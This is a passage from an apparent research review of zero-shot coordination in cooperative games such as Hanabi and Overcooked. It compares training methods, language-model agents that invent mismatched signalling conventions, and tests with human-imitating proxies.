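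The list of symmetries may be part of the problem. Gessler and colleagues found that no single list fits every kitchen, since what can be swapped depends on the layout. They relabelled only the ingredients in the recipe. Each new kitchen needs a new list, and its designer can easily miss a symmetry. In Yōkai, Other-Play worked only after the designers thought to include rotations of the board.

The effect of adding starting states ranged from no real difference in the Grounded Coordination ring to a tripled score with strangers in the simple Demo Cook kitchen. This is consistent with each explanation being right in a different kitchen. An onion in the pot is good evidence of an onion recipe, whoever put it there, so a chef who has seen enough situations can interpret it. But the meaning of a broccoli left on the middle counter depends on the convention two partners have developed. In recordings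 of the games, Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents signal this way and strangers respond by stalling or repeatedly serving the same wrong dish. The diagnosis from Hanabi therefore also applies to Overcooked when the recipe is hidden.

Limited vision also creates a problem that Hanabi doesn't have. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information hidden by the rules and information hidden by a player's viewpoint. A Hanabi player sees every move the partner makes, but a chef with a narrow view may not know where the partner is. Yang and colleagues tested several methods in Burrito-PO, a similar cooking game in which each chef sees a 7 × 7 window. The methods included Expected Return Symmetries, the version of Other-Play with learned relabellings.

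The Hanabi method scored below Fictitious Co-Play in two kitchens (101 against 142, and 37 against 57) and about the same in the other two. Yang and colleagues' own method, which trains an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next, scored 249 and 78 in the first two kitchens. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Hanabi method, which assumes partners trained by the same rule, because the test used 12 partners with assorted habits. That makes it a test of ad hoc teamwork, which a household robot would also need.

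### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* counts over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked and notes that almost all of them test agents in the kitchen where they trained. In Cross-Environment Cooperation, a method from Jha and colleagues, a single agent trains by self-play, without varied partners, but in a new kitchen each time, drawn from a generator that can produce billions of solvable layouts. The agent can't memorise a route through a kitchen it has never seen, so it has to learn habits that work in most kitchens. The hope is that these habits also suit most partners. Jha and colleagues report that their agents did better with real people than competing methods.

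*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) set a harder test. Agents trained on generated kitchens and then had to cook in the five standard ones. The best of four methods for generating kitchens used a second learning program to design them. Agents trained this way averaged 13.1 points, less than one soup per game, while agents trained on the five test kitchens averaged 216.8. The gap is partly because useful kitchens are hard to generate. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible to cook in, and many others required long walks. With unfamiliar partners, the best agents often did only slightly better than an agent that moved at random.

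These researchers also dispute what Cross-Environment Cooperation achieved, saying that its agents trained on variations of the kitchens used to test them. When they retrained such agents and tested them in 32 other layouts, made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simple kitchens, the average score was 0.46. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity*, which shares two authors with the original study, reports that training excluded the five standard kitchens and that the method also worked in 100 other kitchens not used in training.

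Both accounts can be true, because the 100 kitchens came from the same kind of generator as the training kitchens and the 32 did not. The 0.46 figure comes from what Ruhdorfer and colleagues call a preliminary analysis, so it may partly reflect how they retrained the agents. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about the word "unseen", since a kitchen can be new to an agent and still be of a familiar type.

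The 2026 study also found that variety in kitchens isn't enough. In a simple foraging game, two agents score only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with plain self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new places. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation coped with new places but did worse with new partners, because each had learned its own general habits.

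The study's solution, Cross-Environment Co-Play, puts the two kinds of variety together:

1. Six partners train separately by self-play across many generated kitchens.
2. The program keeps early, middle and late copies of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play.
3. A new agent trains with these copies across generated kitchens, and also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later.

In the foraging game, this agent scored about twice as much as Cross-Environment Cooperation when both the places and the partner were new. It also had the best average cross-play score in the standard kitchens, although only the rival methods had trained on them. Methods trained on a single layout failed in the 100 additional kitchens.

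The researchers recruited 73 people online. Each person was assigned either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit and played one 200-step game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher with people than all five rivals, including Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Its behavior in Coordination Ring suggests that it did adapt. With a well-trained partner, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot and leave the last one for the partner to add. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to a fuller pot and finish one soup by itself.

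State blocking also gets good results with people, although it trains in only one fixed kitchen. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play 60-second games in all five kitchens, and state blocking scored highest in every one, ahead of Cross-Environment Cooperation. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and it trains for 30 million steps, compared with 3 billion for Cross-Environment Cooperation. The two winning methods have not been compared directly, and in each study the researchers' own method won. Both methods had agents practise with partners who did things differently.

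### Training on a single game

Hanabi is comparable to a single Overcooked kitchen. The cards come in a new order each game, which gives agents more variety than a standard kitchen does, but the cards in the deck, the hint rules and the scoring stay the same. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that an agent trained in one kitchen scored far lower in the other four, which differ only in layout. Similarly, there is little reason to expect a Hanabi agent to cope with a sixth colour or fewer hint tokens unless its designer varied these in training.

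Such variation would be easy to add, but the foraging game suggests it would leave private conventions in place. An agent could use red hints to mean "discard" in every version of the game that has red cards. Its designer would still need varied partners, or one of the methods from Hanabi, to remove the habit. It seems natural to combine varied kitchens with high-entropy training, since each addresses a problem the other may miss. The agent that did best with the 73 people trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, a hundredth of the largest value that Forkel and colleagues found useful, so there is plenty of room to try a larger one.

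It is also unclear how much of the original gap in Hanabi came from poor coverage. SmartBot's crashes in 2019 came from unexpected moves and didn't involve conventions, whereas the clash over colour hints was a true conflict between conventions. Gessler and colleagues' procedure could help separate these two causes in Hanabi, because a simulator can start a game from any saved position. But each position would have to include the hints given so far, and an agent can't practise reading a stranger's hints without assuming something about what the stranger meant by them.

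## What changes when the agents use natural language?

Hanabi's rules forbid players from explaining their hints, but people who work together usually can explain themselves because they share a language before they meet. A nurse who says "hold this" can expect a colleague she has never met to understand her. If AI agents can use words the same way, private conventions may be a problem only for agents that have to invent their own signals. Lessons from Hanabi would then matter less for agents built on large language models.

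Language can help in three ways. It can describe the task, so that an agent reads the rules instead of learning them from millions of games. It can supply associations that people already share, such as red for danger. It can also let partners tell each other what they see and intend. The objection to Hanabi is mostly about this last use, but most of the experiments are about the first two.

### Writing the game down in words

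In the usual Hanabi simulator, an agent receives the game as a long string of bits, and the meaning of each bit depends on the number of players. An agent trained for two players therefore can't process a three-player game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) replaced the bits with a text template that lists the tokens, the stacks, the visible hands and the hints so far, so a third player only adds a few lines. It also replaced the moves with short phrases, such as "reveal blue 2".

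One network turns the description of the game into a list of numbers, f(s), and another does the same for each move, g(a). The estimated value of a move is

Q(s, a) = f(s)ᵀ g(a)

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The agent can rate any number of moves this way, including some that never came up in training. It learned by ordinary self-play, and the number of players could change during training. Sudhakar and colleagues say it is the first agent that can play with any number of players from two to five. They also report that it cooperates with agents trained by other algorithms.

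This flexibility lowers the agent's score somewhat. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent scores at least 20 in self-play with two, three or four players and about 18 with five. High-entropy agents score over 23 with each number of players, but a separate agent is needed for each number. Language here is just a convenient way to write down the state of the game. The agent never chooses its own words, and its hints are the same as any other player's.

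Hu and Sadigh's earlier paper, *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), uses language to choose a convention. A person describes the strategy they expect from the agent, and a language model turns the description into a rough policy. The agent then learns to play well without straying too far from that policy. In Cat and Dog, someone could write that the light means "cat", and the pair could score 10. Zero-shot coordination rules out this sort of agreement, but a person with a robot at home has no reason to avoid it.

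### Nine small games

Agents built on language models can play as soon as they have read the rules, without training on the game. Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds. A *text agent* receives the rules, its role and the history of the game, then replies with a move. A *code agent* reads only the rules and writes a program for both seats before the game starts. Both kinds received instructions to aim for a good score with independently developed partners.

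The researchers used small games because failures in full Hanabi are hard to explain. A player may have misread a hint, forgotten one, or planned badly. The table shows how often two text agents running the same model failed badly, which means, for example, scoring 0 or less in Cat and Dog, or below the safe 50 in Ad-Hoc Conventions.

| Game | What the players have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
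|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal which pet it is, or pay to reveal it | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Do much the same for ten rounds, learning the right answer after each | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | As above, but Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Use a move to show which of two cards one holds | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
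| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Change places through a gap with room for one | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column separately and hit a rewarded cell | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, though each player sees different numbering | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues count seven of the nine games as failures for both models, because games this simple should almost never go badly wrong. That is a little harsh on Grok in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where it failed in about two games out of 50. But these agents played with copies of themselves, which should have made coordination easier.

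### Two natural meanings for one light

The models played the version of Cat and Dog with a safe score of 5. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the choice of code was arbitrary and that the safe 5 was available. It then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat, and turned on the light. GPT-5.2, as Bob, wrote that the natural convention was "on" for dog, since a light is an active warning. It guessed dog, and the pair lost 10 points.

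Bard and colleagues saw the same clash in 2019 between agents that disagreed about colour hints, but the cause was different. Agents trained by self-play learn a convention with their partners, whereas Gemini and GPT-5.2 had never agreed on one. Each made up a reason for using one code and assumed its partner would find the same reason.

Some models didn't form a code at all. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times and found that Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned the light on, whichever pet they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. One possible reason is that these models treated turning the light on as sending a message and leaving it off as staying silent, without accounting for the fact that silence also has to mean something. When paired with itself, Grok averaged −0.75 points, about what Bob would get by guessing at random.

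The models did worse when the researchers told them that their partner was an identical copy. This should have helped, because any consistent habit works between identical copies. GPT-5.2 had been revealing the pet in about 75% of games, but after it was told, this fell to about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on for both cats and dogs. It had no natural code to share with its copy, but it behaved as though it did.

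Code agents failed more like self-play agents do. Five models each wrote six programs per game, and the table shows the average scores.

| Game | Safe score | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

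The same-model averages are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model. The overall pattern is familiar from Hanabi. Many programs tried to agree by putting things in order, but they disagreed about the order. Some paired the cat with "on" because each came first in its pair. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired the cat with "off". A German description could reverse an alphabetical code, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

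### When shared associations help

The last row of the table is an exception. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by playing A or C. Either code can earn 10 points, while playing B earns a safe 8. Other-Play and similar methods would take the 8, because nothing in the rules favours either code. The code agents shared a habit of putting things in order, so nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. They averaged 9.53 with programs written by other models, about 1.5 points more than the safe choice.

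The same habit lowered their scores in the original Tiny Hanabi. Only one code gets the best payoff in that game, and it matches A with 2 and C with 1. Some programs used it, while others stuck with alphabetical order. As a result, programs by different models averaged less than the 8 points they could have got by playing safe.

Hayler and colleagues built another game to study this conflict. One lever pays 1.01 if both players choose it, slightly more than any other lever, and the description of another mentions a big red arrow. Either choice would be fine if everyone made it, but Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six of its programs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more.

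Language also makes it harder to exclude shared associations from zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues intended to do. This was easy when agents saw only numbers, but a language model reads the rules in words, and words carry associations. A designer who wants to exclude them now has to do so deliberately.

The best results came from Hint-Guess, a game in which players need shared habits of communication. Each player holds several cards with two features, such as a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. If the target were 1A, the hinter would show the matching card, so showing 3C implies that the target is 2B. People often reason this way in conversation when they draw conclusions from what someone could have said but didn't.

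When four language models played with one another as text agents, they gave the hint a person would give in every game of the three simpler types. In the hardest type, which combines resemblance with this kind of exclusion, they gave that hint 94% of the time and won 92% of the games. Each model played only 12 games of each type as hinter, and all the failures came from Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In wider tests, text agents matched the average human win rate of 75%. Code agents did poorly at Hint-Guess. They sorted the cards alphabetically or used the cards' positions, and none of their programs took into account what the hinter had chosen not to show.

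Hint-Guess is the best evidence for the objection. Language models have picked up human habits of communication that agents trained on card games would have to discover. But the clue in Hint-Guess either resembles the target or deliberately differs from it, so the players have something to reason from. When the signal was a light, which has nothing to do with cats or dogs, the models invented a connection.

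### Newer models and more thinking

Results so far are mixed on whether the problem disappears as models improve. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the right policy for Cat and Dog. When playing Alice, they revealed the pet, and when playing Bob, they bailed out if they saw only a light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), did much worse than its 14-billion-parameter relative.

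When GPT-5 mini was allowed to write more reasoning before answering, its average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that extra reasoning made small models more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. They report the same trend for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 each have a standard error of about 1, so there may be no trend.

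In three newer models, more effort helped. The table shows how often each revealed the pet as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 overall but reveals the pet far less often. The Gemini models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro used its cat code, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing Alice, revealed the pet in all 20 of its games with four partners. It scored exactly 5 in every game, which a pair can do only if Alice reveals the pet. General ability doesn't seem to predict which models will reveal the pet. Developers may still be able to train this habit quite easily, since even small models have it.

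### Agreeing on a rule in plain words

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short set of written principles (a *coordination-friendly definition*) and include it in every agent's instructions. The definition serves the same purpose as the shared learning rule in zero-shot coordination, since it applies to any game and doesn't specify a convention for any particular game.

In their hand-written version, an agent must avoid any policy that uses a signalling code an equivalent code could replace, or that gives the players roles they could equally well swap. This is close to a verbal statement of Other-Play, except that the agent has to imagine the relabelling itself. Revealing the pet passes this test, but using "on" to mean cat fails because "on" could equally well mean dog.

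They also had language models search for a better version:

1. GPT-5.4 proposed five definitions.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge without seeing any definition.
3. A critic, also a language model, revised each program to comply with a given definition.
4. The revised programs played each other, and their average score became the score of the definition.
5. Over 20 rounds, GPT-5.4 altered the more promising definitions, and the search kept a new one only if it held up against the others.

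The winning definition is about a third as long as the hand-written one. Agents following it should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. This is closer to off-belief learning, in which an agent can't count on the partner to know why it acted.

Text agents that used the hand-written definition failed less often in six of the nine games with Grok 4.1 Fast and in five with GPT-5.2. These are some of the average scores, again with the same model in both seats:

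| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without / with | GPT-5.2, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 / 5.00 | 4.50 / 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.8 / 50.0 | 82.7 / 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 / 8.22 | 8.92 / 7.64 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 / −15.9 | −13.0 / −13.7 |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.84 |

In a further test of Cat and Dog, four models played in every pairing. They averaged 3.3 points without help and 4.3 after reading examples of good coordination in other games. With the definition, every pairing scored exactly 5. Each pairing played only five games, so the difference between 3.3 and 4.3 may be luck, but the consistent score of 5 with the definition is hard to attribute to luck.

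Code agents benefited much less. The definition narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play only in the game with the red arrow and in Cat and Dog, where it raised the average score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46. The programs changed in response to the definition but seldom handled unusual cases. The definition found by the search made Grok a better text agent than the hand-written one did, and it slightly improved play between different models. It did not help other models' programs work better with programs by the same model.

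In all these tests, both partners had the definition. Suppose that in Cat and Dog only one agent, the careful one, has it, and the other always signals with the light. When the careful agent plays Alice, it reveals the pet and the pair scores 5. When it plays Bob, it sees only a light and bails out for 0.5. The average is 2.75, much better than two agents with conflicting light codes would get, but only about half of what two careful agents would get.

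### Too much caution

The models' original mistake is *over-coordination*, or relying on a convention that their partner may not share. The definition can cause *under-coordination*, where they don't use a convention they could safely have used.

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, revealing the answer in all ten rounds earns 50 points. But the players learn the right answer after each round, so Bob can bail out of the first round for half a point, see what Alice's signal meant, and rely on that meaning in later rounds, for a total of 90.5. Grok averaged 95.8 because it usually started guessing in the first round. With the definition, it revealed the answer every time and scored exactly 50.

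The definition forbids all arbitrary codes, even one that both players have just watched develop. An arbitrary code is dangerous when Alice can only hope that Bob shares it. After a few successful rounds, she has good evidence that he does, even though another code would have worked equally well. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning would have the same problem, because it treats the partner's past signals as random even when they have worked well.

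They consider under-coordination less harmful, since over-coordination can end in disaster. Results from Brittle Bridge, where the players lose 1,000 points if the bridge collapses, support this view. With the definition, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, because both players often waited for the other to go first and long delays count as failures. But its average score over 50 games rose from −149.7 to −15.9, which is too high for even one collapse to have occurred.

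The caution in Ad-Hoc Conventions is harder to defend, since Grok, playing with a copy of itself, gave up 46 points per game to avoid a 4% risk of failure. But programs written by different models averaged 25.5 without the definition and 36.2 with it, though the first figure has a standard error of 14. It seems sensible for an agent to be careful with a new partner and become less so as evidence builds up, but neither definition specifies how to do that.

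### Language models at the Hanabi table

Hayler and colleagues also tried a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens, one life and a maximum score of 9. Text agents scored well below the 7.7 that high-entropy training reaches. Smaller models did worse than larger ones, and neither definition helped.

In one game, GPT-5.2 knew that one of its cards was a 1, but not that it was yellow and therefore useless, because a yellow 1 was already on the table. It then drew a red 1, which was playable, and Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1". Taken literally, the hint told GPT-5.2 only that the new card was also a 1. But GPT-5.2 assumed that a good partner would never hint at a useless card, a convention that many human players follow and call the Good Touch Principle. It concluded that both cards must be playable, played the older one and lost the game with a score of 0.

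The largest study of language models in full Hanabi is by Ramesh and colleagues, who tested 17 models in teams of two to five. Each model played ten games at each team size in each of two setups, Watson and Sherlock. In Watson, a model sees the current state of the game and the hints that players have received. In Sherlock, a program also lists what each card could still be, and the instructions give strategy advice and ask the model to work out probabilities. In a third setup, Mycroft, four of the best models had to keep track of the hints themselves, using only their notes from the previous turn.

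Models trained to reason before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. The best averaged 15 to 18 in the Sherlock setup. The extra help in that setup made most of the weaker models worse, apparently because the longer instructions confused them. All four models lost points in Mycroft, with OpenAI's o3 losing about 1.2 and o4-mini about 3.7.

These scores are lower than high-entropy training's 24, and the real gap is larger because Ramesh and colleagues let teams that lost all three lives keep their points instead of scoring zero. Scores also depend heavily on the setup. An earlier benchmark gave DeepSeek R1 a score of 6 in two-player games, but here it scored 14.2 with a simple prompt. The 17 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

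The best models scored about as well as the bottom quarter of 80,699 human games that the researchers collected from the website BoardGameGeek. Besides struggling to understand their partners, the models also had trouble keeping track of the hints they had received. A player that can't remember its hints will do badly even if it understands perfectly what they were for. When another model graded the notes from Mycroft for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3-mini got 0.46 and o4-mini 0.25.

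This makes it hard to find the cause of a particular failure. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tried questioning models at fixed points in a game, which Hayler and colleagues say had limited success. The paper also added a step in which the agent reasons about its partner's beliefs and another that checks its answer for fatal mistakes. Asking agents to speculate more about their partners can backfire, though. When Ramesh and colleagues added a helper that guessed at partners' intentions in two-player games, one game reached 23 points but a few others ended below 10, and they dropped the helper.

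They are more hopeful about how agents play with unfamiliar partners. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored higher than all-o4-mini teams and lower than all-Grok-3-mini teams. In five-player games, replacing one o4-mini with Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points. Scores didn't collapse the way they did in 2019 when self-play agents were paired with strangers. Language models are trained on much of the same human writing, some of it about Hanabi, so their habits are plausibly more alike.

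But this result comes from one pairing of models, with the same instructions and a generous scoring rule. It can't establish the claim in the paper's summary that cross-play improves smoothly with ability. The Good Touch game would have scored above zero under that rule, since a yellow 1 was already on the table.

### Does practice at Hanabi improve anything else?

Ramesh and colleagues also report that a model trained on Hanabi got better at other tasks. This is the most direct claim that a skill learned in Hanabi carries over. Earlier agents could hardly have shown this, because they could only output Hanabi moves. A language model reads and writes text in every task, so a skill it learns in one could at least transfer to another.

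The researchers started with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and about 6,000 examples from games played by o3. In each example, o3 had rated the possible moves from −1 to 1. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each, and reinforcement learning made the answers with higher-rated moves more likely. Its average Hanabi score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 in the Sherlock setup and from 1.7 to 8.3 in Mycroft. The researchers tested it on shuffles it hadn't trained on, but it always played with copies of itself.

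They then compared it with the original model on four other tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group Guessing Game, first run | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group Guessing Game, second run | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| EventQA, 64,000-token texts | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| EventQA, 128,000-token texts | 62.6% | 66.8% |
| EventQA, 800,000-token texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| IFBench, average of ten tries | 30.9% | 31.5% |
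| IFBench, right at least once in ten tries | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025, average of ten tries | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, right at least once in ten tries | 73.3% | 73.3% |

EventQA tests whether a model knows the order of events in a long text, IFBench tests whether it follows instructions exactly, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The gains on IFBench and AIME are tiny. The 1.7-point gain on IFBench is five more prompts out of 294, and the change in the average is smaller than its margin of error. The gain on EventQA is larger and grows with the length of the text, but a search tool picked out passages for the model, so it never had to read 800,000 tokens.

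The result that bears on cooperation comes from the Group Guessing Game, in which ten agents each name a whole number and win if the total matches a hidden target within 50 rounds. They don't see each other's numbers or know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Each run had 200 games, so the 12-point difference has a standard error of a little under 5. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it, especially since the second run gave nearly the same result.

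It's less clear that the model had become more cooperative. If all ten agents add 5 to their numbers, the total jumps by 50, so they do better if they make small changes and remember what happened after earlier ones. A model that had only learned to keep careful notes could win more often without reasoning about the other agents at all. The training in Mycroft rewarded good moves that depended on careful notes, and the model's answers grew longer as it improved. All ten agents were also copies of the same model, so this test of self-play doesn't show whether the model would cooperate better with unfamiliar partners.

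Ramesh and colleagues compare the model trained on Hanabi only with the original. They could also compare it with a copy given the same amount of training on a single-player puzzle, with ratings from o3, answers of similar length and the same need to take notes. If that copy improved as much in the guessing game, then Hanabi's cooperative side would have contributed nothing. Training several copies on Hanabi would also help, since a single run can turn out unusually well.

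The flat score in mathematics counts somewhat in the paper's favour, because training that merely taught the model to write more before answering might have improved its mathematics too. The most natural reading is that practice at Hanabi made the model better at tracking a changing situation, and that this helped elsewhere. That would be a real transfer, though not of the skill that made Hanabi interesting.

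### Letting agents talk

The objection to Hanabi is that agents can't explain themselves to a partner in their own words, and they can't in any of these experiments either. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its agents can talk while they work on mazes. Hayler and colleagues single it out as one of the few studies that don't assume every agent runs the same model in the same software.

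A free and reliable channel would make Cat and Dog trivial, since Alice could say "it's a cat". In that sense the objection is right. Many Hanabi conventions are substitutes for sentences the players aren't allowed to say.

An agent that can use natural language still has to notice when it needs to explain itself. Agents can already tell Bob plainly what is there by revealing the pet, for a 5-point penalty. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol usually chose not to, because they expected a light to be enough. An agent that is wrongly sure it will be understood has no reason to say more, even if talking is easy. Real explanations also take time and attention, which a driver at a junction or a surgeon may not have to spare.

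A simple experiment could test how much of the problem a language channel removes. Two different models could play Cat and Dog with the option of sending one sentence, for a penalty that varies from 0 to 8 points. If they send it whenever it's worth the penalty, then Hanabi's ban on talking does make coordination look harder than it is. If they still rely on the light when the penalty is a single point, then the problem is how they judge what a stranger will understand, and letting them talk won't fix it.

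## Does a high score with other programs predict being a good partner to people?

Almost all the scores come from programs playing with other programs. Researchers hope that an agent that cooperates with unfamiliar programs will also cooperate with people. For this to be true, a good result with partners from separate runs of one method has to carry over to agents built by other methods, then to programs that imitate people, and finally to people. In Hanabi, agents score lower across these steps, and some drop far more than others. Few experiments test agents with people, and those that do suggest that even a good score with people doesn't capture everything people want from a partner.

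### Agents built by other methods

In Yōkai, Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents did about as well with partners from a different implementation of Other-Play as with partners from their own. People don't use Other-Play, so this result doesn't show that the agents would be good partners to people.

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, distinguish cross-play within one method from cross-play between methods. With J(a, b) again standing for the expected score of agents a and b, a method M has two scores:

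within-method score = average of J(a, b), where M produced both a and b

between-method score = average of J(a, b), where M produced a and another method produced b

The between-method score depends on which other methods are in the pool, so scores from different pools aren't comparable. A pool full of zero-shot coordination methods may also favour agents of that kind. Lucas and Allen therefore added a one-sided test, in which agents trained to play with strangers are paired only with agents from three methods that weren't designed for that.

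Agents trained with Other-Play or off-belief learning reportedly score worse when paired with agents trained by other methods than with agents trained by their own. Off-belief learning is meant to produce the same policy in every training run, but nothing in its training prepares that policy for partners who play differently. Agents trained in other ways are unlikely to learn that policy by chance.

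Lucas and Allen's method, Any-Play, trains two agents together, a specialiser and an accommodator. The specialiser receives a hidden label and learns to play in a different style for each label. The accommodator has to work out the label from the specialiser's moves and respond well to that style. Any-Play agents scored highest when paired with agents trained by other methods, and nearly matched the best scores when paired with agents trained by the same method. However, Lucas and Allen chose the pool of agents themselves.

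The same problem appears in cooperative volleyball, where two players try to keep a ball in the air. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, an agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 27 passes with a copy of itself, and one produced by a genetic algorithm averaged 32, but together they managed only 13 to 15. Each did better with a simple scripted bot than with the other learned agent.

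The paper's solution gives an agent a library of policies. The agent infers from its partner's moves which policy the partner is using, then switches to it. This restored the number of passes to about 32 with the genetic-algorithm agent and 27 with the other. But the partner's policy was already in the library, which would not be true of a person's policy.

Even agents trained with the same method can have conflicting conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* paired agents from different levels of off-belief learning in Hanabi. Level 1 scored an average of 21.09 with itself but 19.33 with level 5. Level-5 agents treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable, but level-1 agents don't reliably use it that way. When level 5 played a card immediately after a colour hint from level 1, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when the hint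 came from another level-5 agent. Levels 2 to 5 played well together, which suggests that an agent can play well with a partner whose conventions are mostly a simpler version of its own.

A partner could also adjust over several games, but according to the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Nekoei and colleagues showed in 2023 that the zero-shot methods of the time struggled with this too.

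### Programs that imitate people

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compared cross-play with three other tests, which paired agents with Color Bot, Rank Bot and Clone Bot. Color Bot and Rank Bot are learned agents that prefer to hint at colours and ranks respectively. Clone Bot is a human proxy that learned to copy moves from 208,974 games on Board Game Arena.

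Their own methods train a series of agents. The level-1 agent learns to play as well as it can with a random player, the level-2 agent does the same with the level-1 agent, and so on up to level 5. The sequential version finishes training each level before starting the next, while the synchronous version trains all levels at once. A third version adds a final agent that trains with every level.

| Method | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
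|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
| Synchronous levels plus a final agent | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |
| Synchronous levels | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| Sequential levels | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |

Cross-play scores are somewhat useful for predicting performance with Clone Bot, since the same three methods score highest in both. But they are a poor guide to Other-Play, which scores 4.6 points higher than sequential training in cross-play and 4.5 points lower with Clone Bot. Results also depend heavily on the partner. An off-belief agent, for example, does extremely well with Color Bot but is mediocre with Rank Bot.

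Cui and colleagues also found signs that Hanabi agents fail partly because their training covers too few game states, as happens with agents in Overcooked. The sequential level-5 agent lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with the level-4 agent it trained with, but in about 20% of games with level-4 agents from other runs. In over 90% of these failures, the agent had rated the fatal play as good and every safe alternative as harmful. A misread hint could explain why the play looked good, but it less easily explains why the safe moves looked bad. Training all the levels at once, so that each partner kept changing, reduced failures with agents from other runs to 0.6% of games.

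### A common test with human proxies

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tries to make such tests comparable by giving everyone the same proxies for human players. Its designers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then built two proxies for each number of players. Pure imitation worked badly, and imitators playing with copies of themselves lost all three lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. An imitator that makes one odd move soon reaches a position its human examples don't cover.

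The designers therefore trained each proxy in two stages:

1. A network learns to predict a person's next move from everything the player has seen so far. Call this policy π_BC, for behavioural cloning.
2. A copy of the network, π_HP, practises with itself by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from π_BC.

The second stage minimises

loss = (1 − λ) × (ordinary reinforcement learning loss) + λ × D(π_BC ‖ π_HP)

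where

D(π_BC ‖ π_HP) = Σ π_BC(a) log [π_BC(a) / π_HP(a)]

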